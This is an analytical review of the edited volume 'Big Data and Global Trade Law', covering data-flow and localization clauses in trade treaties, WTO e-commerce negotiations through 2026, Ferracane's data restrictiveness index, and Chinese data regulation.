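# Big Data and Global Trade Law, edited by Mira Burri (Cambridge University Press, 2021)

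## The book, its argument and its reception

*Big Data and Global Trade Law*, which has an introduction and sixteen chapters, is about whether trade treaties, many of them older than the commercial Internet, can govern data that crosses borders. Mira Burri, a professor of international economic and Internet law at the University of Lucerne, edited the book, and Cambridge University Press published it online on 9 July 2021. "Big data" has no settled definition, but scholars usually use the term for large, varied datasets that grow quickly.

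Burri explains in *Introduction* that the book came out of a conference in Lucerne in November 2018. The conference was part of a research project on big data and trade governance, sponsored by the Swiss National Science Foundation. The foundation also gave a grant for open-access publication, according to the open-access library OAPEN, so the book is free to read. With a few exceptions, the contributors last checked their web sources on 1 July 2020, and they leave out the Covid-19 pandemic. The book therefore describes the law as of mid-2020, and what it reports about negotiations or companies needs checking against later events.

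In Part I, Burri maps the data clauses in trade agreements, Manfred Elsig and Sebastian Klotz explain how such clauses spread from treaty to treaty, Martina Ferracane estimates what restrictions on data cost, and Andrew Mitchell and Neha Mishra propose new rules for the World Trade Organization. Part II covers newer technology, with chapters by Anupam Chander on artificial intelligence, Emmanuelle Ganne on blockchain, and Daniel Gervais and Xavier Seuba on intellectual property. Part III covers privacy and other individual rights, with chapters by Urs Gasser, by Svetlana Yakovleva and Joris van Hoboken, and by Kristina Irion. In Part IV, Henry Gao writes on China, Rodrigo Polanco on Latin America and Patrick Leblond on Canada, while Florent Thouvenin and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux ask whether data ownership would help the European Union's digital market. Susan Aaronson's short closing piece urges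 policymakers to treat data as different from other things that countries trade.

Most of the contributors are lawyers, but Ferracane writes as an economist and Elsig as a political scientist. Ganne works for the WTO, which may influence her recommendation that it play a larger role.

### The trade law behind the book

The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set trade rules for most of the world's states. They took effect in 1995, after governments negotiated them in the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and a third, TRIPS, covers intellectual property. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can take the dispute to a panel and then to the Appellate Body. A losing member that does not comply may face trade sanctions.

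The GATT applies to goods in general, whereas much of the GATS depends on what each member has promised. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, every member attached a schedule to the GATS stating how far it would grant market access and national treatment in particular service sectors. Market access means that the member imposes no quotas or similar limits on supply. National treatment means that it does not favour its own suppliers over foreign ones.

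Members make these promises separately for four ways of supplying a service: across the border, to a customer who travels abroad, through a local branch, and through staff who travel to the customer. *The Scheduling of Specific Commitments under the GATS*, a set of slides from the Pacific trade agreement PACER Plus, gives a sample entry for hotels and restaurants. Under limitations on market access, the entry for cross-border supply is "unbound", meaning that the member has promised nothing. The entry for consumption abroad is "none", meaning that the member keeps no limitations.

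A state that breaks one of its obligations can still win its case under the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS. It must show that the measure serves an aim listed in the treaty. For data, the relevant aims are public morals, public order, and compliance with other laws, including those that protect the privacy of personal data. The state must also show that it does not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. Much of the debate about privacy and trade is about whether data protection laws would pass these tests.

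Two or more states can also take on duties that go beyond the WTO's by signing a preferential trade agreement (PTA). Most of the newer rules on data have appeared in PTAs, including the CPTPP, which eleven Pacific-rim states concluded in 2018.

### Burri's argument

Burri begins with the value of data, which she accepts that the familiar comparison with oil conveys, though she considers the comparison flawed. Companies used to sell a product for money and learn very little about the buyer. Now every contact with a customer yields information, and firms such as Facebook and LinkedIn give services away to get it. The firms that moved early gained market power, and governments have also come to see the ability to handle data as a source of strength.

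No single field of law governs this activity. Binding and non-binding regimes overlap, nationally and internationally, often with no hierarchy to settle which prevails. Many of the rules do not mention data, because their drafters were dealing with older problems. Lawyers must therefore work out how trade law bears on big data from provisions on other subjects.

Burri argues that trade law has been particularly slow to react. She describes the WTO's rules as "still in their state of 1994", fit for tangible goods and brick-and-mortar businesses, and says that change has come only through bilateral and regional deals. She made a similar case in *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements* (2017), where she wrote of the WTO's "failed adaptation". Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because her own first chapter, part of *Global Trade Law and Policy in the Age of Big Data*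 (2021), lists an agreement on information technology products, its update in 2015, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017. There she writes, more carefully, that WTO law "has not fundamentally changed".

That version has held up well, though on one point the situation is now worse than she described. Burri treated a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions as a minimum for progress, since WTO members had only renewed a temporary one. The temporary ban, in place since 1998, expired on 30 March 2026 after some members blocked its renewal, as the World Economic Forum reported in *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). In response, 66 members that account for about 70% of world trade agreed to apply an E-Commerce Agreement among themselves for the time being. It covers consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection, and the participants promise not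 to charge the duties.

WTO members disagree over whether this counts as new WTO law. By July 2026 the group had 67 members, but the full membership had not reached the consensus needed to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan objected to the group's plan to use the WTO's director-general and staff without consulting the other WTO members, though not to the agreement's substance. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangement was operating, and the United States said that the agreement was not a WTO agreement. The General Council, where all WTO members sit, met again in October and took no decision on the lapsed ban, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

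Burri argues that national rules on privacy, security or intellectual property can be serious barriers to trade even when governments adopt them in good faith, because logistics companies and manufacturers, as well as Internet firms, depend on cross-border data flows, and AI developers need data to train on. She also sees "data protectionism" rising, especially since Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, as states keep data at home so that their own law applies to it. She wants trade law to develop mechanisms that reconcile economic interests with privacy and other non-economic interests.

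Burri argues that regulation in general has become less centred on the state, and that trade forums should likewise open themselves to other participants within a transparent framework. This might reduce the scepticism of those who think trade negotiators are the wrong people to decide about privacy or AI, and it would address the weak democratic accountability of trade forums. She suggests Internet governance as a model, along with "middle-out" approaches that combine rules from above with rules from below. She considers the WTO unresponsive so far and places more hope in PTAs. Her example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, though she says only that it "at least partially" points this way. Burri does not specify who would take part, at what stage of a negotiation, or what would happen when the public and the negotiators disagreed.

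### Is an online game a good or a service?

An example from Burri's first chapter shows the difficulty with old rules. The lists of services that governments used when they wrote their GATS schedules did not include online games. Somebody now has to decide which category such a game belongs in, and a state's duties depend on the answer.

If a country wants to cap the number of foreign online games on its market and tax them more heavily than local ones, the trade rules it faces depend on whether a game is a good or a service. If it is a good, the GATT applies, which Burri calls more binding than the GATS, the treaty on services. The GATT's rules against quotas and discriminatory taxes cover goods generally, so they apply even if the country made no specific commitment on games. A game that reaches the player without a disc or other physical medium is more naturally classed as a service. The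 country must then determine which service sector it belongs to, and Burri lists four candidates: computer services, value-added telecommunications, entertainment and audiovisual services.

Virtually all WTO members have made far-reaching commitments on computer services. If the game is classified as one, the cap would breach market access and the tax would breach national treatment, unless an exception applied. If it is classified as an audiovisual service, most members could keep both measures, because they have committed to little in that sector. The EU has argued strongly for the audiovisual classification so that it can keep supporting local content, and China's culture ministry has reportedly classed online games as cultural products.

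A tribunal may not be able to settle how to classify an online game by reading members' schedules more closely. Chander describes the method of classification in his chapter on AI, in *From E-Commerce to Big Data and AI* (2021). Many WTO members based their schedules on the provisional 1991 version of a United Nations product classification, and later revisions have not entered WTO law. Each service should fall under only one heading. A more specific heading takes precedence over a more general one, and a composite service falls under the heading that gives it its essential character. These rules seem to count against classifying an online game under "computer services", but they do not clearly decide between entertainment and audiovisual services. In a case about electronic payments in China, the panel doubted that one could tell which of two headings was more specific without a detailed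 examination.

Data also moves while somebody plays, and it is uncertain whether that flow needs its own classification or belongs to the service. Burri mentions a proposal to treat data separately as a good, by analogy with electricity, which she finds a bit odd.

However, Burri allows that general principles might cope with new inventions better than laws written for specific technologies would. The central WTO principles are general in this sense, because they forbid discrimination without reference to any technology. One of two disputes that support this point is *US–Gambling*, decided on appeal in 2005. Antigua complained about American restrictions on gambling services supplied from abroad, and the adjudicators found that the United States had violated its market access commitments. The case confirmed that GATS commitments apply to services delivered electronically, and it clarified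 the defence of public morals and public order.

In *China–Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body went further. China denied that its commitments on audiovisual material covered electronic distribution. The Appellate Body ruled against it because the terms in China's schedule were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Chander points out that it did not matter whether electronic distribution had been feasible when China joined the WTO.

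Chander concludes from these cases that the GATS can cover services that run on AI. Burri is more doubtful, and her view is more persuasive for the online game. The ruling against China means that a broad term can cover a new technology, but it gives little help when several broad terms could each cover the same product, as they could with the game. An earlier finding that the GATT and the GATS are not mutually exclusive does not help much either, since both could apply. The courts' ability to update the law by interpretation also depends on a dispute system that Burri, in a note, describes as being in crisis.

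### Blockchain and the end of TradeLens

Ganne examines blockchain, a shared database that many computers hold in identical copies so that no single party can quietly alter the record. She argues that it could cut the paperwork of international trade and help governments carry out WTO agreements, for instance by making customs documents and certificates of origin easier to check. She writes that this would require states to recognise electronic documents and settle questions of liability and privacy, and that the WTO is well placed to help coordinate the work.

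Her leading example was TradeLens, a platform that IBM and the shipping company Maersk built to connect freight forwarders, customs authorities and banks. Ganne described it as "fully operational" and reported the claim that it processed ten million events a week. Maersk announced on 29 November 2022 that it would close the platform (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*, 2022). Maersk said that the technology was viable, but that TradeLens had not achieved the global industry collaboration it needed or become commercially viable. The companies planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023.

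Ganne had warned that all such projects were young and might not become viable businesses, so the closure does not contradict her. But it does suggest that she misidentified the main obstacle. Most of her chapter concerns missing or uncertain law, while Maersk blamed other companies' reluctance to join, which legal recognition of electronic signatures would not obviously overcome.

### Reception

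Cambridge University Press lists three comments under "Reviews" on its page for the book. Thomas Cottier of the World Trade Institute in Bern calls it essential reading on the move from analogue to digital trade rules. Bryan Mercurio of the Chinese University of Hong Kong calls it "the leading collection on big data and trade law", and Gregory Shaffer of the University of California, Irvine, praises the contributors as leaders in the field. These are endorsements, so they are weak evidence of how scholars judged the book. Cottier has also worked with Burri, who used to work at the World Trade Institute and edited *Trade Governance in the Digital Age* with him in 2012.

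Searches by title and editor, in English and German, found no independent review in a scholarly journal. This is not unusual for an edited volume, but it means that nobody appears to have assessed the collection as a whole in print, including whether its chapters fit together.

Citation counts give only a rough idea of the book's influence. The publisher's page showed 17 citations in May 2026, which may understate the book's use because scholars often cite a single chapter of a collection, and a count for the volume can miss those references. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists only two citing works, both from 2021 and both on data governance. One is about how different regimes order personal data, and the other is about "European values" inside data flows. Irion, who wrote the book's eleventh chapter, is an author of both, and Burri is an author of the second. On this evidence,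 the early citations came from people connected with the book and concerned data governance more than the classification of services, but the sample is too small to show what the wider field has taken from the book.

Burri has continued this work by co-editing the *Cambridge Handbook on Digital Trade Law*, which the World Trade Institute's *Professor Mira Burri* lists as forthcoming in 2026.

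## Treaty rules on data flows and data localization

A rule on data flows requires a government to let businesses send data electronically across its borders. A ban on data localization stops a government from making businesses store or process data within its territory. The two overlap, since a country that forbids data to leave in effect forces companies to keep it there. But a law that requires companies to keep a local copy, while letting them send other copies abroad, would violate only the ban on localization.

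Treaties differ in how strictly they bind states to rules on data flows and data localization. Under a soft commitment, such as a promise to "endeavor" not to restrict data, a trading partner can hardly prove a breach, because the state need only show that it made an effort. A hard, or binding, commitment uses words such as "shall allow", and a partner can object if the state doesn't comply.

Burri (2021), in *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, counts both kinds with TAPED, a dataset of digital trade clauses that she introduced with Polanco. It covers 347 PTAs that states concluded between 2000 and 2019, of which 184 have provisions related to digital trade. On a narrower count, 109 have provisions specifically on electronic commerce, and 79 of those have a chapter on it. Far fewer have general rules on data:

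| Subject of the provision | Soft | Binding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows in general | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Data flows in financial services | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Data flows in telecommunications | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Data localization | 1 | 11 | 12 |

Fewer than one in six of the 184 preferential trade agreements had a general provision, even if each of the 28 such provisions belongs to a different treaty. Binding rules were much more common in finance and telecommunications, where moving data is part of the service.

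None of these treaties clearly defines a data flow. Burri finds that negotiators tend to use the term broadly, to cover any information that crosses a border as part of a product or service. They have not distinguished personal data from other kinds, such as the readings that one machine sends to another. A single purchase can also cause several data flows, so data does not follow the same routes as the trade it supports.

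### From "shall endeavor" to "shall allow"

The earliest clauses on data flows required almost nothing. Jordan and the United States mentioned a need to continue the free flow of information in a joint statement accompanying their 2000 agreement. Nicaragua and Taiwan included the idea in a treaty in 2006, but only as a subject for cooperation, and several later treaties copied this approach. South Korea and the United States went slightly further in 2007, agreeing that they "shall endeavor to refrain from" unnecessary barriers to electronic information flows. That promise is weak because a state could defend a barrier by saying either that it had tried to avoid it or that the barrier was necessary.

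Mexico and Panama agreed on the first binding rule on data flows in 2014. Each country "shall allow" people and companies from both countries to send electronic information into and out of its territory. These transfers must comply with the applicable law on personal data, so a privacy law could still narrow the right. A year later, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru wrote a more detailed rule into the revised protocol of their trade bloc, the Pacific Alliance. They modelled it on the negotiating text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States was then helping to draft.

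The United States signed the TPP in 2016 and withdrew in 2017. The other eleven states turned the agreement into the CPTPP but kept its e-commerce chapter unchanged, so in Burri's view the chapter still largely reflects American efforts.

Bans on data localization came later, starting with a 2015 treaty between Japan and Mongolia, and nearly all of them are binding. The TPP's negotiators were already working on binding rules by then, which may explain why so few of the bans are non-binding.

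The EU was more cautious, promising in its 2018 agreement with Japan only to reassess within three years whether the treaty needed provisions on the free flow of data. Burri takes this as a sign that the EU wanted to tie any such provisions to the standards of the GDPR, its data protection law. The EU and Japan have since agreed on binding rules, in a protocol that took effect in July 2024.

### The duty and its exception in the CPTPP

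Article 14.11 of the CPTPP requires each member to allow electronic transfers of information across borders, including personal information, when the transfer is for the business of a "covered person". A covered person is, roughly, an investor or service supplier from another member, but not a financial institution. Burri expects the rule to reach most data that travels over the Internet, though she notes that the word "for" may require some link between the transfer and the business. Article 14.13 prohibits a member from requiring covered persons to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Neither rule applies to government procurement, and a separate annex deals with financial data.

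A member can depart from either rule to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective", as long as it does not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The measure also must not restrict transfers, or the location of facilities, more than the objective requires.

The CPTPP's conditions resemble those in Article XIV of the GATS, but the GATS article has a closed list of objectives and the CPTPP has none. Burri thinks this gives CPTPP members more autonomy but also creates legal uncertainty, since a panel would have to decide which objectives are legitimate.

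Article 19.11 of the USMCA keeps much the same exception for data flows. Article 19.12, which bans localization, has no such exception, so a government defending a localization law would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which borrow the closed list from the GATS. The USMCA is therefore stricter on localization than the CPTPP, although people often treat the two as a single model.

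Suppose a CPTPP member passes a law requiring every company that offers medical consultations by video to keep patient records on servers inside the country. A company from another member objects because it runs its service from data centres in its own country. The law makes local facilities a condition of doing business, so it breaches Article 14.13 unless the exception applies.

The government explains that it wants to protect patients' privacy, and a panel would probably accept this aim as legitimate. The panel would then examine how the government applies the law. If local companies could get permission to use foreign cloud services and foreign companies could not, the law would probably fail as arbitrary discrimination.

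If the government treats both alike, the case depends on whether the law restricts more than it needs to. The company would argue that encryption and strict access controls protect records wherever the server is. The government could reply that a foreign court might order the company to hand over records held abroad, and that encryption is little help when the company has the key. That worry is reasonable but does not explain why the law rules out storage in countries with equally good safeguards. A law that allowed storage there would be much easier to defend.

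The result could differ if the government's real aim were to build up a local data-centre industry. The GATS exceptions do not list this aim, but under the CPTPP the government could at least argue that industrial policy is a legitimate objective. It would still struggle to show that the law was not a disguised restriction on trade. However, a GATS case might never reach the exceptions if the country had made no promises about medical services from abroad.

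### How a few governments' wording spread

States rarely draft these clauses from scratch. In *Data Flow-Related Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Klotz examine 99 PTAs from 2000 to 2018 that have at least one data-related provision. They code each treaty on 74 variables and combine these into measures that include how much the treaty covers, how far it eases data transfers, and how many ways it gives states to depart from its rules. Coverage varies widely, and e-commerce chapters range from 17 words to more than 3,200, with an average of 793.

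Elsig and Klotz then compare the wording of 62 e-commerce chapters in English, using plagiarism-detection software. The program looks for runs of at least six identical words, ignoring punctuation, numbers and capital letters. They group the chapters by how much text they share. The program dropped four chapters that had too little in common with the rest.

The remaining chapters fall into five main clusters. The first contains treaties signed by the United States or Singapore, the second follows an Australian approach, and the third follows a Canadian one. The fourth consists of the TPP, the CPTPP and related agreements, including the USMCA, and the fifth consists of recent EU treaties. The EU's agreement with Canada shares more wording with earlier Canadian treaties than with other EU treaties. Elsig and Klotz conclude that a small group of "rule-makers" supplies the models that others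 adopt.

The 2006 agreement between Nicaragua and Taiwan, which Burri identifies as the first preferential trade agreement with a provision on data flows, belongs to the American and Singaporean cluster, although neither the United States nor Singapore signed it. Still, shared wording cannot show why a government accepted a clause. The government may have given in to a stronger partner or copied a text that suited it.

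Elsig and Klotz also ask whether treaties change what governments do at home. They compare their measures with an index of domestic restrictions on digital trade for 31 economies. More restrictive economies tended to have less far-reaching commitments on data transfers, with a correlation of about −0.25. They therefore doubt that restrictive governments use treaties to bind themselves to reform. However, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance among 31 cases.

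Elsig and Klotz's comparison of texts also leaves out seven treaties between Latin American countries that were available only in Spanish. The treaty chapters they grouped do not include the agreement between Mexico and Panama, which contained the first binding rule on data flows, or the Pacific Alliance protocol. Polanco's chapter on the convergence of data rules in Latin America is useful because of this gap.

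The treaties Burri lists suggest that the region both created its own rules and adopted rules from elsewhere. Mexico and Panama had their binding rule before anyone signed the TPP. The Pacific Alliance, three of whose four members were helping to negotiate the TPP, then borrowed from the TPP draft, and Chile and Uruguay followed the same template in 2016. Such borrowing makes treaty texts more alike, but the privacy laws that apply alongside them can remain quite different.

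### Should the WTO adopt these rules?

Mitchell and Mishra want WTO-wide rules on data flows and localization, along with rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Leblond uses the example of Canada to warn against bringing the CPTPP and USMCA provisions into the WTO, because they could make it harder for states to regulate data at home.

In the example of the invented law on medical records, the foreign company's rights under the GATS depend on whether the country happened to list medical services, perhaps decades ago. A general rule of the kind that Mitchell and Mishra favour would apply whether or not the country had listed them. But it would also make every restriction on data a breach unless the government could justify it. A government that has not yet worked out its data policy cannot know which future laws it could justify, especially if the treaty leaves "legitimate" undefined.

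Adding privacy rules to the package would only partly address this concern, because a duty to have a privacy law gives a panel no guidance on how strict that law may be. The concern is also greater at the WTO than in a small group of like-minded states, because WTO members regulate data in very different ways and can rarely agree to amend a rule that turns out badly.

The United States, which had done the most to promote these rules, later changed its position for a reason close to Leblond's. In October 2023 the Office of the US Trade Representative withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, localization and source code in the WTO's e-commerce talks. It said it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about how to regulate these matters. The United States remained bound by the USMCA, whose members were due to begin a joint review in July 2026. The treaty expires in 2036 unless all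 three members agree to extend it.

### What the WTO text contains

The other participants finished negotiating the E-Commerce Agreement in 2024. It neither requires parties to allow data flows nor bans data localization. The text is attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Much of the agreement concerns practical matters such as electronic signatures, contracts, invoices and customs forms. Of the subjects in Mitchell and Mishra's proposal, it covers privacy and cybersecurity. Parties must have a legal framework to protect the personal data of e-commerce users, but on cybersecurity they promise only to try to strengthen their defences and cooperate.

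The law on medical records would therefore not breach any data flow or localization rule in this agreement, though the country would still have to respect its GATS commitments. On these two subjects, the negotiators did what Leblond advised, but seemingly because they could not agree on the rules. Article 35 allows the parties to negotiate "outstanding issues" later.

An exception in Article 25 of the agreement allows a party to restrict cross-border data transfers to protect personal data and privacy, provided that its law offers some way to make transfers under conditions that apply generally. This exception is curious because the agreement imposes no duty to allow transfers.

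It could become important if the parties add such a duty later, because it is easier to satisfy than the CPTPP's exception. A government would not have to prove that its law avoids arbitrary discrimination or restricts transfers no more than necessary. The medical records law might still fail if it offered no lawful way to send records abroad. But a system like the EU's, which allows transfers once certain safeguards are in place, would have strong protection.

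### Ratification and the dispute over the agreement's status

The agreement will take effect thirty days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts once for each of its 27 member states, so the EU and eighteen others would be enough. The WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* reports that the organisers called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target" in June 2026. At that time 73 members supported the text, though not all had joined the interim arrangements. Some governments are still at an early stage. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, notes that Switzerland opened a consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027.

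Until the full membership adopts the agreement, the participants cannot simply use the WTO's dispute system, so they have copied its procedures into an annex. Their own committee takes the place of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, and arbitrators will hear appeals. The agreement creates no rights or duties for WTO members that have not accepted it.

The agreement's status is still disputed despite these arrangements. The participants chose the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to receive their acceptances. At the General Council in October 2026, the United States argued that she had no authority to do so while the agreement remained outside the WTO's rules, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The United States has not joined the agreement, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the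 talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026).

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

The United States wanted more than most other members on customs duties. It sought to make the WTO's ban on duties on electronic transmissions permanent, whereas Brazil and India wanted a shorter extension, according to Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. The sponsors of a compromise, led by the United States, proposed keeping the ban until 31 December 2030, a date they said "worked for nearly all WTO Members", according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group. But the WTO decides by consensus, and the ban lapsed.

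Members also disagreed about what the ban covered. When someone buys a film online, "electronic transmission" could mean only the signal that carries the film, or the film as well. A government that wants to tax digital imports benefits from the narrower reading. The E-Commerce Agreement settles the question for its parties by including the content.

Even after the lapse, some countries cannot charge duties on downloads, because the CPTPP and many other PTAs permanently ban them. The E-Commerce Agreement will also prohibit these duties between its parties once it takes effect, though the parties may still charge internal taxes and must review the ban in the agreement's fifth year. India has joined neither the CPTPP nor the E-Commerce Agreement, so it has more freedom to introduce duties. The E-Commerce Agreement will not protect American companies while the United States stays out, so they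 will have to rely on the PTAs their government has signed.

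## The cost of data restrictions and the control of data

In *The Costs of Data Protectionism*, Ferracane reviews the economic evidence available by 2020. She concludes that data restrictions make local firms less productive and reduce trade in services, though she calls the evidence scarce. Her two main estimates come from studies she co-wrote, and both rely on the Data Restrictiveness Index, which scores 64 economies from 0 (completely open) to 1 (virtually closed).

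### How the index works

Rules on sending data abroad contribute up to 0.5 points, half of the index. Within this half, bans on transfer and requirements to process data locally together have a weight of 0.5. Requirements to store data locally and conditional flow regimes, which let data leave only on certain conditions, each have a weight of 0.25. A rule scores 0.5 if it covers specific data, such as health records, and 1 if it covers all personal data or a whole sector.

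Suppose that a country bans the transfer of health records only, but has storage and conditional-flow rules for all personal data. The ban scores 0.5 and the other two rules score 1 each, so the cross-border half comes to:

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.375

If the country then also banned the transfer of accounting records, the two narrow bans would together score 1, and the result would rise to the maximum of 0.5. Banning the transfer of all personal data, a much heavier restriction, would give the same score.

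The other half of the index covers rules on the domestic use of data. Data retention and administrative requirements can each raise the index by up to 0.15, and individuals' privacy rights can raise it by up to 0.1. Sanctions and a residual category can each add 0.05.

These weights, which Ferracane and her colleagues based on experts' opinions, produce some odd comparisons. A country could score 0.18 if it makes companies appoint a data protection officer, assess privacy risks, report breaches and delete personal data on request, and sets fines as a percentage of revenue. A country whose only rule is that companies must store all personal data locally would score 0.125, although a foreign supplier would probably find that rule the greater obstacle to trade. This scoring may help explain why France and Germany rank as the most restrictive economies after Russia, China and Turkey.

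### What the estimates predict

One of the two studies combines the index with data on firms' productivity in a group of developed countries. It predicts that lifting data restrictions would raise productivity by about 4.5% on average, with larger gains in data-intensive sectors such as retail and information services. Domestic rules reduced productivity slightly more than cross-border ones.

In the other study, Ferracane and Erik van der Marel predict that imports of services would rise by 5% on average if countries lifted their restrictions on cross-border data flows, and by more than 50% in Russia and China. Domestic rules had no statistically significant effect on these imports.

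The figure for Russia and China is the least reliable, because the estimate assumes that the rules on data change while a country's other barriers stay the same. China also blocks many foreign websites and limits foreign ownership in telecommunications, so many foreign suppliers would still be unable to sell there.

Ferracane also disputes the claim that localization creates jobs. She cites press reports that a billion-dollar Apple data centre created only 50 full-time jobs. Localization may also make computing more expensive for local companies. In 2015 a small Microsoft server cost $0.024 an hour in Brazil, while the cheapest secure one elsewhere cost $0.015, so a customer who had to use a server in Brazil paid 60% more. However, this comparison does not show what share of a company's total costs goes to servers.

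Some of the other evidence is weaker. Ferracane cites a survey in which nearly two-fifths of Indian service exporters said that rules on transferring personal data had cost them more than $10 million in lost opportunities. She presents it as evidence about the GDPR, but the survey dates from 2013, three years before the EU adopted that law.

None of this shows that a country would be better off without its restrictions, and Ferracane does not say that it would. She accepts that some may be necessary for privacy or national security, and that some local data-processing firms would benefit from them. She also concedes that the index leaves out policies that could support the use of data, such as basic data protection and consumer protection. If people share more data or buy more online because they trust the law to protect them, the index counts the burden of that law but not its benefit. Ferracane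 replies that domestic rules meant to raise trust have shown no positive effect on firms' productivity, but productivity is a poor measure of what individuals gain from privacy.

### Later estimates that include trust

The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, written with the WTO and published in February 2025, tries to measure both the costs of data regulation and its effect on trust. The researchers used a business questionnaire and the WTO's model of global trade, according to ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025). They estimate that if every economy fully restricted its data flows, global GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%.

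They also find that the world economy would suffer if no country regulated data flows. The best result came from open regimes with safeguards. If all countries adopted these, exports would rise by 3.6% and global GDP by about 1.8%, according to the summary of the findings in the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*. Global Solutions Initiative (2026), a policy brief that draws on the same work, adds that GDP could rise by more than 4% in low- and lower-middle-income economies.

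These figures cannot confirm or refute Ferracane's because they measure GDP and exports, while hers measure productivity and services imports. But they change the policy advice. A regime that allows transfers with safeguards seems much like the conditional flow regime that adds to a country's score on Ferracane's index, yet in the later work it does better than having no rules. That result depends on how well the researchers measured trust, which is harder to observe than the price of a server, but including an uncertain benefit is better than implicitly assuming it is zero.

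### China and the security argument

Some governments give other concerns more weight than economic cost. Gao (2021), in *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics*, distinguishes three interests in data: companies want it to move freely, consumers want privacy, and states want security. He associates the United States mainly with free movement, the EU with privacy, and China with security.

Gao traces how Chinese regulation moved from equipment to data. In 1996 the government required all international connections to pass through official gateways. It later restricted software that could bypass them, such as virtual private networks, and made websites and users liable for prohibited content. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data in China, and to pass a security assessment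 before sending any of it abroad.

The category is broad. Official guidance from 2016 included websites with more than a million daily visitors and platforms with more than ten million registered users. Smaller operators could also qualify if a breach might, for example, seriously harm the government's image. Gao notes that the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is responsible for security but not for helping the industry grow. The agency therefore has little reason to weigh the economic losses that Ferracane describes.

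China's position in trade talks followed from this. In a 2019 submission to the WTO's e-commerce negotiations, it acknowledged the importance of "trade-related aspects of data flows" but made security a precondition. Gao thinks the words "trade-related" could exclude services such as Google's search engine, which are arguably not traded because users don't pay for them.

China has since added the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021. CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* places them with the Cybersecurity Law at the centre of the country's legal framework for data. Companies outside critical infrastructure have three main ways to send personal information abroad: a government security assessment, a standard contract with the recipient, or certification.

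In March 2024 the regulator relaxed these requirements. A company that sends abroad the names and addresses of 50,000 customers in a year no longer needs any of the three. One that sends the health records of 20,000 patients must still pass a security assessment, because health data is sensitive and the threshold for sensitive data is 10,000 people. The regulator also exempted transfers needed for contracts with individuals, such as hotel bookings and online purchases.

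Gao expected Chinese data regulation to become more sophisticated and more pervasive. The rules have become more detailed, but they have also become lighter for routine transfers, which suggests that commercial interests carry more weight than his account implied. Ferracane's index would hardly reflect this easing, because a conditional regime for personal data scores 1 however lenient its conditions are.

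Other governments may see China's large e-commerce industry as evidence that strict control works. Gao warns that the industry may have succeeded "in spite of" that control, because of China's enormous home market. A small country that adopted the same rules would not have a market of that size.

### How data differs from other traded things

In *Data Is Different*, Aaronson gives reasons other than state security for controlling data. People can trade the same data many times within moments, and its location is hard to determine, so officials may struggle to tell what counts as an import. Some data crosses borders without being sold. Much data is also personal, and the people it describes cannot manage it or bargain over its use.

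Aaronson tests several comparisons for data. Oil is a poor one because only one user can burn a given barrel, while many can use the same data. Treating data as labour draws attention to people who supply it without pay, and some scholars have proposed "data labour unions" to bargain for them. Aaronson finds this comparison useful internationally as well. Industrial countries once feared that competition would drive down working conditions, so they created the International Labour Organization to agree on common standards. She suggests that data may need a similar body if the WTO does not take on that role. She wants governments to give people more control over their data before negotiators write rules for moving it.

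Some of Aaronson's reasons weigh against restriction. She describes many kinds of data as public goods and says that limiting their flow can reduce growth and innovation. Strictly speaking, a public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and companies routinely stop others from using their data. It is more accurate to say that one person's use of data does not use it up, which leaves open who should be allowed to use it.

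### Ownership or access?

Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux argue that making people the legal owners of data about them, so that companies would have to pay for it, would backfire. Owners can sell their property, and online services would probably require users to hand over their rights to join. A company could then stop people from using their own data. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can withdraw their consent to future processing at any time.

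Ownership would also make data more expensive to use, because anyone who wanted a large dataset would have to find and negotiate with every owner. Often it is unclear who owns the data, since a group photograph shows several people and one person's genetic data reveals facts about relatives. Supporters of data ownership reply that clear property rights make bargaining easier, but this assumes that lawmakers can first decide who owns what.

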